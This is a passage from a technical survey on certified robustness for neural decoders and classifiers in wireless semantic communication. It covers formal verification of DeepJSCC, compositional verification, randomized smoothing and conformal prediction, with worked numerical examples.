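For photographs, the same sampling found 228 of the 232 failures. These photographs were evidently easy to misclassify, and the system may have misclassified some of them even without an attack. Le and colleagues don't report how many of the ten images the system classified correctly on a clean channel. That number would show whether the failures came from weak systems or strong attacks.

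The number of properties also overstates the amount of evidence. Each image appears in 30 properties, so eight images could account for all 232 failures, and nine for all 263 proofs.

### Attackers that the proofs don't cover

Le and colleagues argue that a system that withstands their attacker, who knows every weight, also withstands less informed ones. But an attacker who knows nothing about the decoder could still send noise outside the box.

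The boxes are also much narrower than the attacker's range of options. For clothing, Le and colleagues divided the trigger range from −1 to 1 into ten intervals of width 0.2. Their definition requires every number in the trigger to lie in the same interval. With 16 features, a random trigger satisfies this with probability 10 × 0.1¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁵. For photographs, their example interval is 0.02 wide, and ten of these would contain a random trigger with probability 10⁻³¹. Other triggers may still produce noise inside one of the boxes, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

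An engineer could get a stronger certificate without a generator by letting the noise on each feature take any value from −√ρ to √ρ and verifying the whole box. The verifier would probably prove fewer properties, but each proof would hold against every attacker within the power limit, including one with a different generator.

### Fewer latent numbers and easier proofs

In another experiment, Le and colleagues varied the number of latent values that the encoder transmits. They tested 900 properties, 300 for each number of values, with stronger noise than before (−5 to 5 dB).

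| Latent numbers | NeuralSAT: proved | Broken | Undecided | α,β-CROWN: proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 98 | 107 | 95 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 | 13 | 98 | 189 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 | 1 | 91 | 208 |

The counts show that smaller systems are easier to verify, but they don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that transmitting fewer numbers makes a system more secure. The systems with 16 latent numbers also had the most counterexamples, and the gradient attack broke 106 of their properties, compared with 91 for the systems with 64.

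Undecided properties may be true, so the number of true properties is between 150 and 193 with 16 latent numbers and between 1 and 206 with 64. The system with 64 could be much less robust than the one with 16, or slightly more robust.

The number of properties proved also depends too much on the verifier to measure security. With 16 numbers, NeuralSAT proved 150 of 300 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 98 of the same 300. Le and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's advantage to the way it selects a strategy for each problem, whereas they ran α,β-CROWN with one fixed configuration.

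The effect of noise power is clearer. As the noise power limit rose from −5 to 5 dB, the number of proofs NeuralSAT found fell from 81 to 35, and the number of counterexamples rose from 66 to 125. Together, these changes are good evidence that stronger noise does more harm.

A small latent size may still be a sensible choice for a link that must be certified, because a verifier can finish the proof. The engineer has to weigh this against any detail the smaller encoder loses.

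Le and colleagues expect VSCAN to work on larger systems because verifiers have handled networks with 120 million parameters. Their results suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to whether verification will succeed. Their system has about 160,000 parameters, yet with 64 latent numbers both verifiers left more than two thirds of the properties undecided.

Other attempts to verify joined networks have had similar trouble. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software for stating properties of several networks at once. In its test on two networks in sequence, one verifier rejected the property and two timed out after an hour.

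### Chaining separate certificates

An engineer can instead verify one stage at a time. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies a standard rule called assume-guarantee reasoning to systems that contain neural networks. Under this rule, if one component guarantees property A, and the next satisfies property P whenever A holds, the two together satisfy P.

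In a semantic link, the first proof would show that the encoder's features stay in a certain set for every permitted blur. Adding the channel's noise limits to that set gives all the signals that can reach the decoder. The second proof would show that the decoder turns each of these signals into an image in another set, and the third would show that the classifier labels every image in that set red.

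Chaining is useful when different companies make the parts. The decoder's maker can publish the set of possible images without revealing the network's weights. If the car's manufacturer later replaces the classifier, only the third proof has to change.

Chaining separate proofs brings back the dependency problem wherever one proof gives the next only a separate range for each value. Suppose interference changes the red and green brightness of the lamp by the same amount t, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Red is 0.8 + t and green is 0.5 + t, so red always leads by 0.3. The decoder's certificate states only that red lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and green between 0.3 and 0.7. The proof for a classifier that compares them must then allow for a red of 0.6 and a green of 0.7, so it fails. Joint verification succeeds because it keeps track of the t that both values share. A chain can also succeed if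 someone knows that the difference matters and includes it in the decoder's certificate.

A limit on mean absolute error is especially unsuitable for verifying the components in sequence, because even the best bound for the large DeepJSCC decoder, 0.08, would allow the lamp to turn from red to green. This kind of verification needs a separate range for each pixel, which bound propagation can supply.

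### Finding the intermediate sets automatically

Duong, Shriver and colleagues automate such chains in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts a large network into pieces and runs an existing verifier on each. It gives priority to cuts where few numbers pass from one piece to the next, as at the latent layer of an encoder and decoder.

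The worked example has two numbers at the cut. The first bounds put them within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose for the second piece to satisfy the property. CoVeNN then samples the first piece, and the sampled values stay within ±2 and ±4. These ranges are probably too narrow to hold for every input, so CoVeNN proposes intermediate bounds of ±3 and ±5.

The verifier can't prove the proposal, but its failed attempt still gives a valid bound. For example, when checking whether a number n is at most 3, it may prove only that 3 − n is at least −1, which means n is at most 4. CoVeNN adopts the ranges the verifier did prove, ±4 and ±7. They are tight enough for the second piece, so the whole property follows. Sampling only suggests which ranges to try, and the verifier proves every range used in the final proof.

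Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on three encoder-decoder networks and four image classifiers, with 20 properties each. The table shows how many properties NeuralSAT proved with and without CoVeNN.

| Networks | Properties | NeuralSAT alone | Chained, first bounds only | Chained, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic encoder-decoder | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Wide encoder-decoder | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
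| Deep encoder-decoder | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Four classifiers | 80 | 11 | 42 | 51 |

Although chaining is looser in principle, it proved more than joint verification here, mainly because the joint problems often exceeded the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. For a system small enough to fit in memory, such as VSCAN's, chaining may lose this advantage and would still be less precise.

The encoder-decoder results are the most relevant to DeepJSCC, but these networks have no channel between the encoder and decoder. The properties limit the error of each output pixel under small changes to the input image. To include a channel, an engineer could split the network at the latent layer and widen the range of each latent value by the noise limit. Nobody has reported how many of the 44 proofs would still hold with these wider ranges.

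The results also depended on the verifier. On the basic encoder-decoder, CoVeNN proved all 20 properties with NeuralSAT but only four with α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues attribute the difference to transposed convolutions, which several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support. Le and colleagues replaced the same type of layer in the DeepJSCC decoder.

### Chains with probabilities

Because no box contains all Gaussian noise, the channel's certificate has to include a probability. If the noise stays in the box 99% of the time, and the decoder and classifier provably work for every signal in the box, the label is right at least 99% of the time. If a second stage also has a 1% chance of failure, the chain works at least 98% of the time. This holds even if the two failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

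*ScenicProver* (2025) describes each component of a system, including learned ones, by a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and considers the probability that the contract holds in a random run. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption is false. Suppose a contract guarantees the right label whenever the SNR is at least 20 dB, and the SNR is lower than that in 95% of transmissions. The contract then holds at least 95% of the time, even if every label is wrong. An engineer therefore also needs to know how often the assumption is true.

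## Randomized smoothing: certificates from added noise

Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it avoids the layer-by-layer analysis that makes bound propagation and complete verifiers hard to apply to large networks, attention layers and decoders that use the syndrome. The receiver adds Gaussian noise to the received signal many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The more often the answers agree, the larger the disturbance that provably cannot change the majority answer. The certificate covers this voting procedure, not a single run of the network.

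### From a majority vote to a radius

Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise on each real axis. Let pA be the probability that the network gives its most likely label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no disturbance shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

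can change the majority label. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

With two labels, the worst case is again a flat boundary, as it was for fixed disturbances against CrossMPT. A disturbance of length r directly towards the boundary lowers the majority label's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB is 1 − pA. Some networks have such a boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, though other networks may withstand larger disturbances.

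### A numerical example

Suppose a receiver classifies the traffic light using 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1. The network labels 900 copies red, 60 green and 40 yellow. If the observed shares were the exact probabilities, the radius would be 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.55) = 0.142.

The shares are only estimates, so Cohen and colleagues replace pA with a lower confidence bound. If the true probability of red were 0.867, the network would output red 900 times or more in only 0.1% of such samples. This gives 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.867. The receiver sets pB to 0.133, the most any other label could have, and gets a radius of 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.867) = 0.111. It picks the candidate label beforehand from a separate small sample, so that the same votes don't both choose the label and measure its support. If the lower bound is below one half, the receiver abstains.

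The receiver can do this without the original image, which the DeepJSCC certificates from Le and colleagues require. If an attacker has added a disturbance shorter than 0.111, it has not changed the majority label, though that label may still be wrong.

The radius limits the total length of the disturbance across all symbols. For 256 symbols of average power 1, the signal has length 16, so a disturbance of length 0.111 is 43 dB weaker than the signal.

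The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the 99.9% lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931, and the radius is 3.20σ even if the network never makes a mistake. With 100,000 copies it is 3.81σ. Stricter confidence has a smaller effect. Allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of a false certificate instead of one in 1,000 lowers the cap for 10,000 copies from 3.20σ to 2.87σ.

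A larger σ gives larger radii but makes the network less accurate, even after training on noisy copies. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of images with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, they correctly classified 44% and certified 12% at a radius of 3. Newer methods do better. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun et al. (2026) improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 9% to 17% by letting the noise level vary with the input.

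### Modulation classifiers

Researchers have tried randomized smoothing on radio modulation classifiers, which are networks that identify a signal's modulation scheme. These networks choose from a short list of labels, so voting applies directly.

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) used noise in two ways. They worked with RML2016.10a, a dataset of 220,000 signals of 128 complex samples each, covering 11 modulation schemes. First, they added ten noisy copies of each signal to the training data. At an SNR of 10 dB, noise with σ = 0.001 or 0.005 raised accuracy at every attack power they tried, while much stronger noise lowered it. This training may make a classifier more robust, but it provides no guarantee for any particular signal.

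They then had the receiver classify 20 noisy copies of each signal, with σ = 0.001, and take a vote. An attacker had perturbed one 64-QAM signal so that the classifier labeled it 16-QAM. The vote was 14 to 6 for 64-QAM, which has a p-value of 0.115, so the receiver abstained at the 95% confidence level. For another perturbed 64-QAM signal, all 20 votes were correct, and the receiver accepted the result.

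Kim and colleagues call this a certified defence, but their test only establishes which label is most common under noise, and the radius has to be calculated separately. If all 20 votes agree, the 95% lower bound on pA is 0.861, which gives a radius of 1.08σ, or 0.0011. If the attack perturbation's norm was larger than that, the certificate didn't guarantee the recovery.

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a low-pass filter because the signals in RML2016.10a have most of their energy at low frequencies, while common attacks spread theirs across frequencies. If the receiver adds noise before filtering, the filter counts as part of the network and the radius formula stays the same. If the receiver filters first, the radius must be divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant.

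On average, the filter and noise together raised accuracy by 19.4% under one standard gradient attack and by 18.2% under another. But for single-sideband AM, the filter removed 9.8 dB of the signal and only 3.0 dB of the attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could also concentrate the disturbance at low frequencies.

It is unclear whether the certificates cover these attacks, because Zhang and colleagues define σ as the standard deviation but elsewhere call its value, 0.001, the variance. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, the 10,000 copies they used cap the radius at 0.0032, while the attacks had sizes of 0.005 to 0.02. Certifying radii of 0.01 and 0.02, which they give as examples, would then take about 10²⁴ copies or more. If 0.001 is the variance, the cap is 0.10 and the certificates could cover the attacks. It is also unclear whether the filter improves the certificates. Zhang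 and colleagues rank filtered smoothing above ordinary smoothing in their conclusion, but when describing the certified results they report that ordinary smoothing consistently outperformed the other models.

More recent defences for modulation classifiers use other methods. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on a range of attacks so that it copes better with new ones, and *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) denoises the signal before classification. Neither method produces a certified radius by itself, but an engineer could put a denoiser in front of the classifier and smooth the combined system, since the radius formula holds for any network.

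The certificate applies at the point where the receiver adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends stating that point, the gain and the radius relative to the signal. These details matter especially under fading. If the channel weakens the signal to a tenth of its amplitude, the receiver compensates by multiplying the received signal, including any disturbance, by ten. A radius of 0.1 after that correction covers only disturbances of up to 0.01 at the antenna.

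### Decoders that output many bits

Voting also works for a short coded block if each possible message is treated as a label. In a long block, the added noise may leave no message with a majority. If each of 1,000 decoded bits is wrong independently in 1% of runs, the whole block is right in only 0.004% of runs. Each bit is still right in 99% of runs, so the receiver can vote on each bit separately. The certified radius for the block is then the smallest radius of any bit.

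All 1,000 confidence bounds must hold at once. Allowing each bit a one-in-a-million chance of error keeps the total at 0.1% and lowers the cap for 10,000 copies from 3.20σ to 2.99σ. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applies the same voting to each pixel's label, with a slightly less strict correction for multiple bounds. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses linear programming to combine separate certificates into a stronger joint one. This can help because a disturbance that flips one output may have little effect on another.

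*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) applies smoothing to a related problem, image watermarking, where the detector has to recover hidden bits from a disturbed image. For semantic communication, an engineer could first reduce the output to a decision. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, by Seferis, Wu and colleagues, does this for generated text, for example by sorting responses into robot commands. In a car, the vote could likewise be between "stop" and "go" instead of among whole images.

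### Decoders that output images

If a decoder outputs an image, every noisy copy gives a slightly different one, so there is no majority. The images can be averaged instead, but *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives loose guarantees. A pixel's average brightness of 0.74 could come from a few extreme values, so the bound has to allow for them. For a disturbance of length σ, the new average is guaranteed only to lie between 0.36 and 0.95.

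They take the median instead. A disturbance of length ε can move the median no further than the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original outputs. For ε = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the pixel's brightness is 0.70 at the lower percentile and 0.78 at the upper, its median stays between those values under the disturbance. With 10,000 copies, the receiver would use roughly the 14.7th and 85.3rd percentiles to allow for sampling error.

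In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) treat the image as a whole. Their method picks the output with the smallest median distance to the others. It then finds a distance R̂ from that output that covers enough fresh outputs for more than half to still lie within it after the attack. For ε = σ and their usual settings, R̂ must cover 87% of the outputs. This guarantees that an attack changes the chosen image by at most 3R̂. The proof uses the fact that two balls that each contain more than half of the attacked outputs must share at least one, which limits the distance between their centres. The distance can be mean absolute error or Euclidean distance, but not PSNR.

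In the experiment closest to a learned decoder, Kumar and Goldstein reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs from 256 measurements, to which an attacker could add a vector of length up to 1. They measured the result by total variation distance, which compares differences between neighbouring pixels and so is unaffected by a uniform change in brightness. They used 10,000 noisy copies to choose each output and a million to certify it, which took one to three minutes per image.

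Centre smoothing can give a very loose bound when the noise has many dimensions. Suppose a decoder outputs the 512 real numbers it receives unchanged. A disturbance of length σ changes this output by exactly σ, but the noisy outputs lie about 30σ apart, so centre smoothing gives a bound of more than 90σ. Bounding the median of each number separately gives 22.6σ, and the Lipschitz constant gives the exact value, σ.

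Nobody appears to have published a randomized-smoothing certificate for a DeepJSCC decoder or a neural decoder for ordinary codes. Le and colleagues state that no earlier method of any kind bounded the error of DeepJSCC. Lei and colleagues smoothed channel decoders, but only to give their attacks a steadier gradient. *A Framework for Learning and Reliability Certification in Neural Polar Decoding* (2026) certifies an average error rate instead. In medical imaging, *SMUG* (2023) notes that it is unclear how effectively smoothing makes image reconstruction robust.

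### Smoothing from the channel's own noise

A wireless channel already adds Gaussian noise, but that noise alone does not smooth a learned decoder, even if the decoder was trained with it, as in DeepJSCC. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) distinguishes training with noise, which changes the network's weights, from smoothing, which builds a new decoder out of many runs of a fixed one. The receiver has only one noisy copy of each transmission, so the channel noise provides only one of those runs.

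Channel noise does provide a weaker guarantee without extra decoder runs, the same limit that applied to fixed disturbances against CrossMPT. On the 49-bit code at 6 dB, an attacker who can't see the noise and sends a disturbance whose length equals the noise's standard deviation could raise the frame error rate from one in 50,000 to at most about one in 1,100. The limit applies to the average over many transmissions and doesn't certify any individual frame.

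To certify a frame, the receiver must add its own noise to the received signal. If it adds as much as the channel did, the noise power doubles and every run of the decoder has a 3 dB lower SNR. Adding noise with half the channel's standard deviation lowers the SNR by 1 dB, and adding noise with twice the standard deviation lowers it by 7 dB. The majority answer may lose less accuracy than a single noisy run, and for a linear classifier with two labels it loses none. The certified radius still depends on how the individual runs perform.

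If the receiver adds noise as strong as the channel noise and uses 10,000 noisy copies, the largest disturbance it can certify over 256 symbols has only 2% of the channel noise's energy. Covering 99% of ordinary noise vectors would require a radius of 24.3 times the channel noise's standard deviation. Even with 100,000 copies, reaching that radius would require enough added noise to lower the SNR by 16 dB. For long blocks, randomized smoothing is therefore better suited to weak deliberate interference than to ordinary receiver noise.

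### Decoder runs per frame

In the radio test by Le and colleagues, each frame took 0.29 milliseconds to send. A receiver that certifies every frame has to finish all the decoder runs for a frame in that time on average, or frames queue up. The table gives the largest radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence, when all copies agree, and the average time available for each run.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Time per run |
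|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 2.9 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.29 microseconds |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 29 nanoseconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.9 nanoseconds |

Researchers usually use numbers of copies near the bottom of this table. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies per image, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. Their 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier took 15 seconds per image on a 2018 graphics card, or 0.15 milliseconds per copy, so it could process only one copy per frame. A five-layer DeepJSCC decoder should be much faster. If it were 100 times faster, the receiver could run about 190 copies per frame and certify a radius of up to 1.8σ. At an SNR of 20 dB, with as much added noise as channel noise, that radius covers an attacker 42 dB weaker than the signal.

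Using fewer copies also leads to more abstentions. On ImageNet, the voting procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, which blocks the message without changing the label. A receiver without enough time to certify every frame could certify a sample of stored frames later, but that would be too late to stop it from acting on a wrong label.

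## Conformal prediction: guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction uses calibration data to turn a network's output into a list of candidates that contains the right answer with a chosen average probability, such as 90%. It needs no access to the network's weights and can run the network just once per message, whereas randomized smoothing may need thousands of runs.

### A demodulator with 99 spare pilots

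A demodulator infers which symbol the transmitter sent, based on the value received. Suppose a neural demodulator assigns a probability to each of four possible symbols. The receiver trains it on some of a frame's pilot symbols and keeps 99 others for calibration.

For each of these 99 pilots, the receiver computes a score, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol actually sent. A high score means the network gave that symbol a low probability. The receiver sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For each data symbol, it outputs every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

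If the threshold is 1.90, a candidate needs a probability of at least 0.15. When the network's probabilities are 0.62, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.02, the receiver outputs the first two symbols. When they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it outputs only the first.

This list contains the right symbol at least 90% of the time if the 99 calibration scores and the score of the data symbol's true value are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The true value's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network gives the right symbols low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer.

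For n pilots and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this rank is larger than n, the receiver has to output every symbol. To avoid this, the receiver needs at least nine pilots for 90% coverage and at least 99,999 for 99.999% coverage.

For a decoder that outputs images, the score can be the error of the decoded image. In the radio test of DeepJSCC, the largest mean absolute error among ten images was 0.082. If a new image were exchangeable with those ten, its largest error over 30 transmissions would be at most 0.082 with probability 10/11 (91%). This limit is lower than the 0.128 that bound propagation gave for the worst of the ten images, but one image in eleven could exceed it.

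### What the 90% is an average of

Exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, a random phase may rotate all the symbols in a frame. Pilots and data symbols are still exchangeable if they share the same phase and have the same kind of noise, but not if the phase drifts during the frame and all the pilots come first.

If the receiver calibrates on each frame's own pilots, the 90% coverage is an average over frames with different noise in the pilots. In some frames the 99 pilots happen to have mild noise, so the threshold is too low. Coverage within a single frame varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

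If a receiver calibrates once, on data from many channel states, its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over those states. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCal*, calibrated a modulation classifier for 90% coverage on 1,024 labelled signals with SNRs from −6 to 0 dB. Average coverage over that range was 90.1%, but coverage was 96.3% at 0 dB and 81.3% at −6 dB. On a link that stayed at −6 dB, the prediction set would omit the correct modulation almost twice as often as intended.

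### First tests in communications

*Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced conformal prediction to communications. They simulated a transmitter with imperfect hardware and a random phase in each frame. In the longer version, *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (2022), the transmitter used eight symbols at an SNR of 5 dB.

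Averaged over 50 frames, the lists from all the conformal methods contained the right symbol more than 90% of the time. An alternative is to output the smallest list whose probabilities, as given by the network, add up to 90%. With few pilots, these lists contained the right symbol less than 90% of the time because the network was overconfident. The conformal lists were longer, but shrank as the number of pilots grew.

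When pilots are scarce, keeping half of them for calibration is wasteful. Cross-validation instead trains one network for each pilot, using all the other pilots, and scores the left-out pilot with that network. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% when α = 0.1, but the measured coverage was still above 90%. The lists were also shorter than with a single split.

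Cohen and colleagues also tested a classifier for 24 modulation schemes, using 4,800 labelled signals for training and calibration. The lists based on the network's own probabilities again fell short of 90% coverage on average, while the conformal lists reached it. Cross-validation with only six networks gave shorter lists than splitting the data in two.

### Choosing the length of the list first

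Sometimes a link can try only a limited number of candidates. A base station may have time to test only two beams, for example, however uncertain the prediction of the best one is. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reverses the procedure, fixing the size of the list and then estimating how likely the list is to miss the right answer.

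Let s₁ to s_N be the calibration scores, and let q be the score of the best candidate left off the list. Their basic estimate of the miss probability is

α̂ = (s₁ + … + s_N + q) / ((N + 1)q).

With 1,000 calibration scores that average 0.2, the estimate is 5.1% if the best excluded candidate has a score of 4, and 20% if it has a score of 1.

The guarantee follows from the ratio of the right answer's score to the average of all N + 1 scores, including its own. By exchangeability, this ratio averages 1. If the list misses the right answer, that answer's score is at least q, so the ratio is at least 1/α̂. Therefore, if every miss counts as 1/α̂ and every success as 0, the average is at most 1. A miss counts as 20 if the estimate α̂ was 5% and as 2 if it was 50%, so confident mistakes count most. This bound on the average doesn't ensure that the estimate is right for each message.

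Su and colleagues tested this on three tasks, each with 500 random splits of the data:

- In interference detection, a Wi-Fi receiver listed which of four subcarriers a narrowband signal might be disturbing.
- In localization, a base station used a range of distances within which its beam would keep at least 70%, 80% or 90% of its ideal gain.
- In beam selection, a base station listed one, two or three of eight beams, based on the phone's location.

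The average penalty stayed at or below 1 in every setting, as the theory requires. But it was often above 1 when calculated with the network's own estimate of the miss probability, which is one minus the total probability of the listed candidates. With that estimate, the penalty was highest for localization at the strictest gain, where the network gave many of the misses a probability close to zero.

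For beam selection, Su and colleagues also let the length vary from message to message and limited only its average. This version adds a safety margin to the share of misses in the calibration data. The sum is a single upper bound on the miss rate for the whole link, and it holds for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. A simple formula gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples, but Su and colleagues used a tighter one. The measured miss rates were consistent with the guarantee.

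### What a link can do with several candidates

The simplest rule is to accept a message when its list has one candidate and request a retransmission otherwise. But even with 90% coverage over all messages, more than 10% of the accepted ones can be wrong. If 80 of 100 lists have one candidate, and these include all ten lists that miss the sent message, then 10 of the 80 accepted messages are wrong, or 12.5%. A link that uses this rule should be calibrated directly on the rate of wrong acceptances. *Risk-Calibrated Semantic Transmission for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Collaborative Inference* does this for a small device that either accepts its own classification of an image or sends parts of the image to a server.

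Links that send images can also use retransmission. *Joint Source-Channel-Check Coding with HARQ for Reliable Semantic Communications* (2026) describes earlier systems that estimate image quality at the receiver, without the original, and request another copy if the estimate falls below a threshold. An engineer could use calibration data to choose that threshold.

For coded messages, the receiver can use an outer code to choose from the list. For example, if the sender has attached a checksum, the receiver can test each message and keep the one that passes. Coding theorists call a receiver that outputs several messages a list decoder, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses results about list decoding to analyse conformal prediction.

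*Conformal Decode-or-Erase* (2026) builds such lists for short packets, with a separate threshold and miss rate for each of several checkpoints. If the receiver may stop at any checkpoint, the miss rates add up, so with five checkpoints at 1% each, the chance that at least one list lacks the right message is up to 5%.

A task model can instead choose an action that is acceptable for every candidate. For example, a car should brake if its list contains both red and green. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) applies this to a transmitter that shares a frequency with a licensed user. The transmitter predicts a set of possible channels to the licensed receiver and picks a power that would cause acceptable interference on all of them. The interference is then at least as likely to be acceptable as the set is to contain the true channel.

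When the list is long, such caution can force the transmitter to use less power. In Simeone and colleagues' example, the channel might either stay as it was or suddenly weaken. A single interval that covers both possibilities also includes everything between them. Scoring each candidate by its distance to the nearest of several predictions gives separate, smaller intervals, so the transmitter could use more power with the same network and the same guarantee.

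### How far coverage can fall

If the channel changes after calibration, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the list contains the right answer. If coverage was 90% and the distance is 0.2, the new coverage is at least 70%.

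This worst case occurs if, for example, a fifth of all transmissions move from channels where the list was always right to a new type of channel where it is always wrong. The distance is then 0.2, and coverage falls from 90% to exactly 70%. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) notes that if only the distance is known, no smaller penalty holds for every event.

The bound is often useless for whole signals. If the noise on 512 real axes becomes 1 dB stronger, the distance between the old and new noise distributions is about 0.93. The bound then allows coverage to fall to zero, although the change would barely affect a good decoder. Comparing the distributions of the scores gives a smaller distance, but the receiver can compute those scores only if it has the correct outputs for the new channel.

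### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by weighting each calibration example by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the example's probability under the new conditions divided by its probability during calibration.

Suppose half of the calibration data came from a 20 dB channel and half from a 10 dB channel, but the link now spends 80% of its time at 10 dB. The 10 dB examples get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the old lists contained the sent message 99% of the time at 20 dB and 81% at 10 dB, their coverage has fallen from 90% to 84.6%. The receiver raises the threshold until the scores below it make up 90% of the total weight. It includes the new message's weight in that total and treats its score as infinite because the true score is unknown.

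This works for covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct answer the same (Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues, 2025, *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*). In the example, the SNR has to be part of the input, because the same received value can indicate different symbols at different SNRs. The method can't correct for a new fault, such as an overloaded amplifier, if the calibration data contain no examples of it.

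According to *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most their average absolute value, so an average absolute error of 0.05 reduces a guarantee of 90% to 85%.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 reduce the effective size of 1,000 examples to about 735. But if the noise on 512 axes becomes 1 dB stronger and the weights depend on the whole noise vector, about 50 million examples have an effective size of one. If the new message alone has more than 10% of the total weight, the threshold becomes infinite and the receiver has to list every candidate. Reweighting is therefore practical for a few measured variables, such as SNR or the type of fading, but not for whole received signals.

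### Two methods from 2026

In *Conformal Semantic Communication*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues calculate the weights from channel state information. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs and on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes, with three fading models. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs kept the intended coverage. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The bound also depends on the effective sample size and on errors in the weights.

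They also derive an SNR threshold below which the coverage target cannot be met. Such a threshold can exist only if the list length is limited, since a receiver that outputs every label always meets the target.

*PhyCal* examines a high-dimensional description of the signal. Zhang and colleagues calibrated a classifier for 11 modulation schemes at SNRs of 10 to 18 dB and used it at −6 to 0 dB. The table gives the results for a target coverage of 90%. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest coverage across SNRs, in percentage points.

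| Calibration | Coverage | Difference between SNRs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, unweighted | 56.8% | 28.4 |
| Original data, weighted | 66.0% | 23.7 |
| PhyCal | 89.9% | 2.6 |
| 1,024 labelled signals from the new channel | 90.1% | 15.1 |

Reweighting recovered little of the lost coverage because it reduced the effective sample size from 1,024 to below 40.

PhyCal uses no labels from the new channel. It makes seven degraded copies of each original signal, five with added noise and two with simulated fading and frequency errors. It then estimates which mixture of the clean and degraded versions best matches signals from the new channel. Every original signal keeps the same weight, so the effective sample size stays at 1,024. PhyCal also trains a small network to predict how far down the classifier's ranking the right answer is likely to be, which lets the threshold adapt to the quality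 of each signal. At a target of 99%, its lists contained an average of 5.3 of the 11 schemes, compared with 6.4 for calibration with labels.

The guarantee is approximate and depends on the simulated copies resembling the new channel. When a receiver moved from 6 metres to 1 metre from the transmitter, the signal became cleaner than the calibration data, and coverage fell to between 77% and 82% for three of the six classifiers. When the channel had long echoes that the copies didn't include, the best versions of PhyCal reached about 84% coverage.

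### Adjusting the threshold during use

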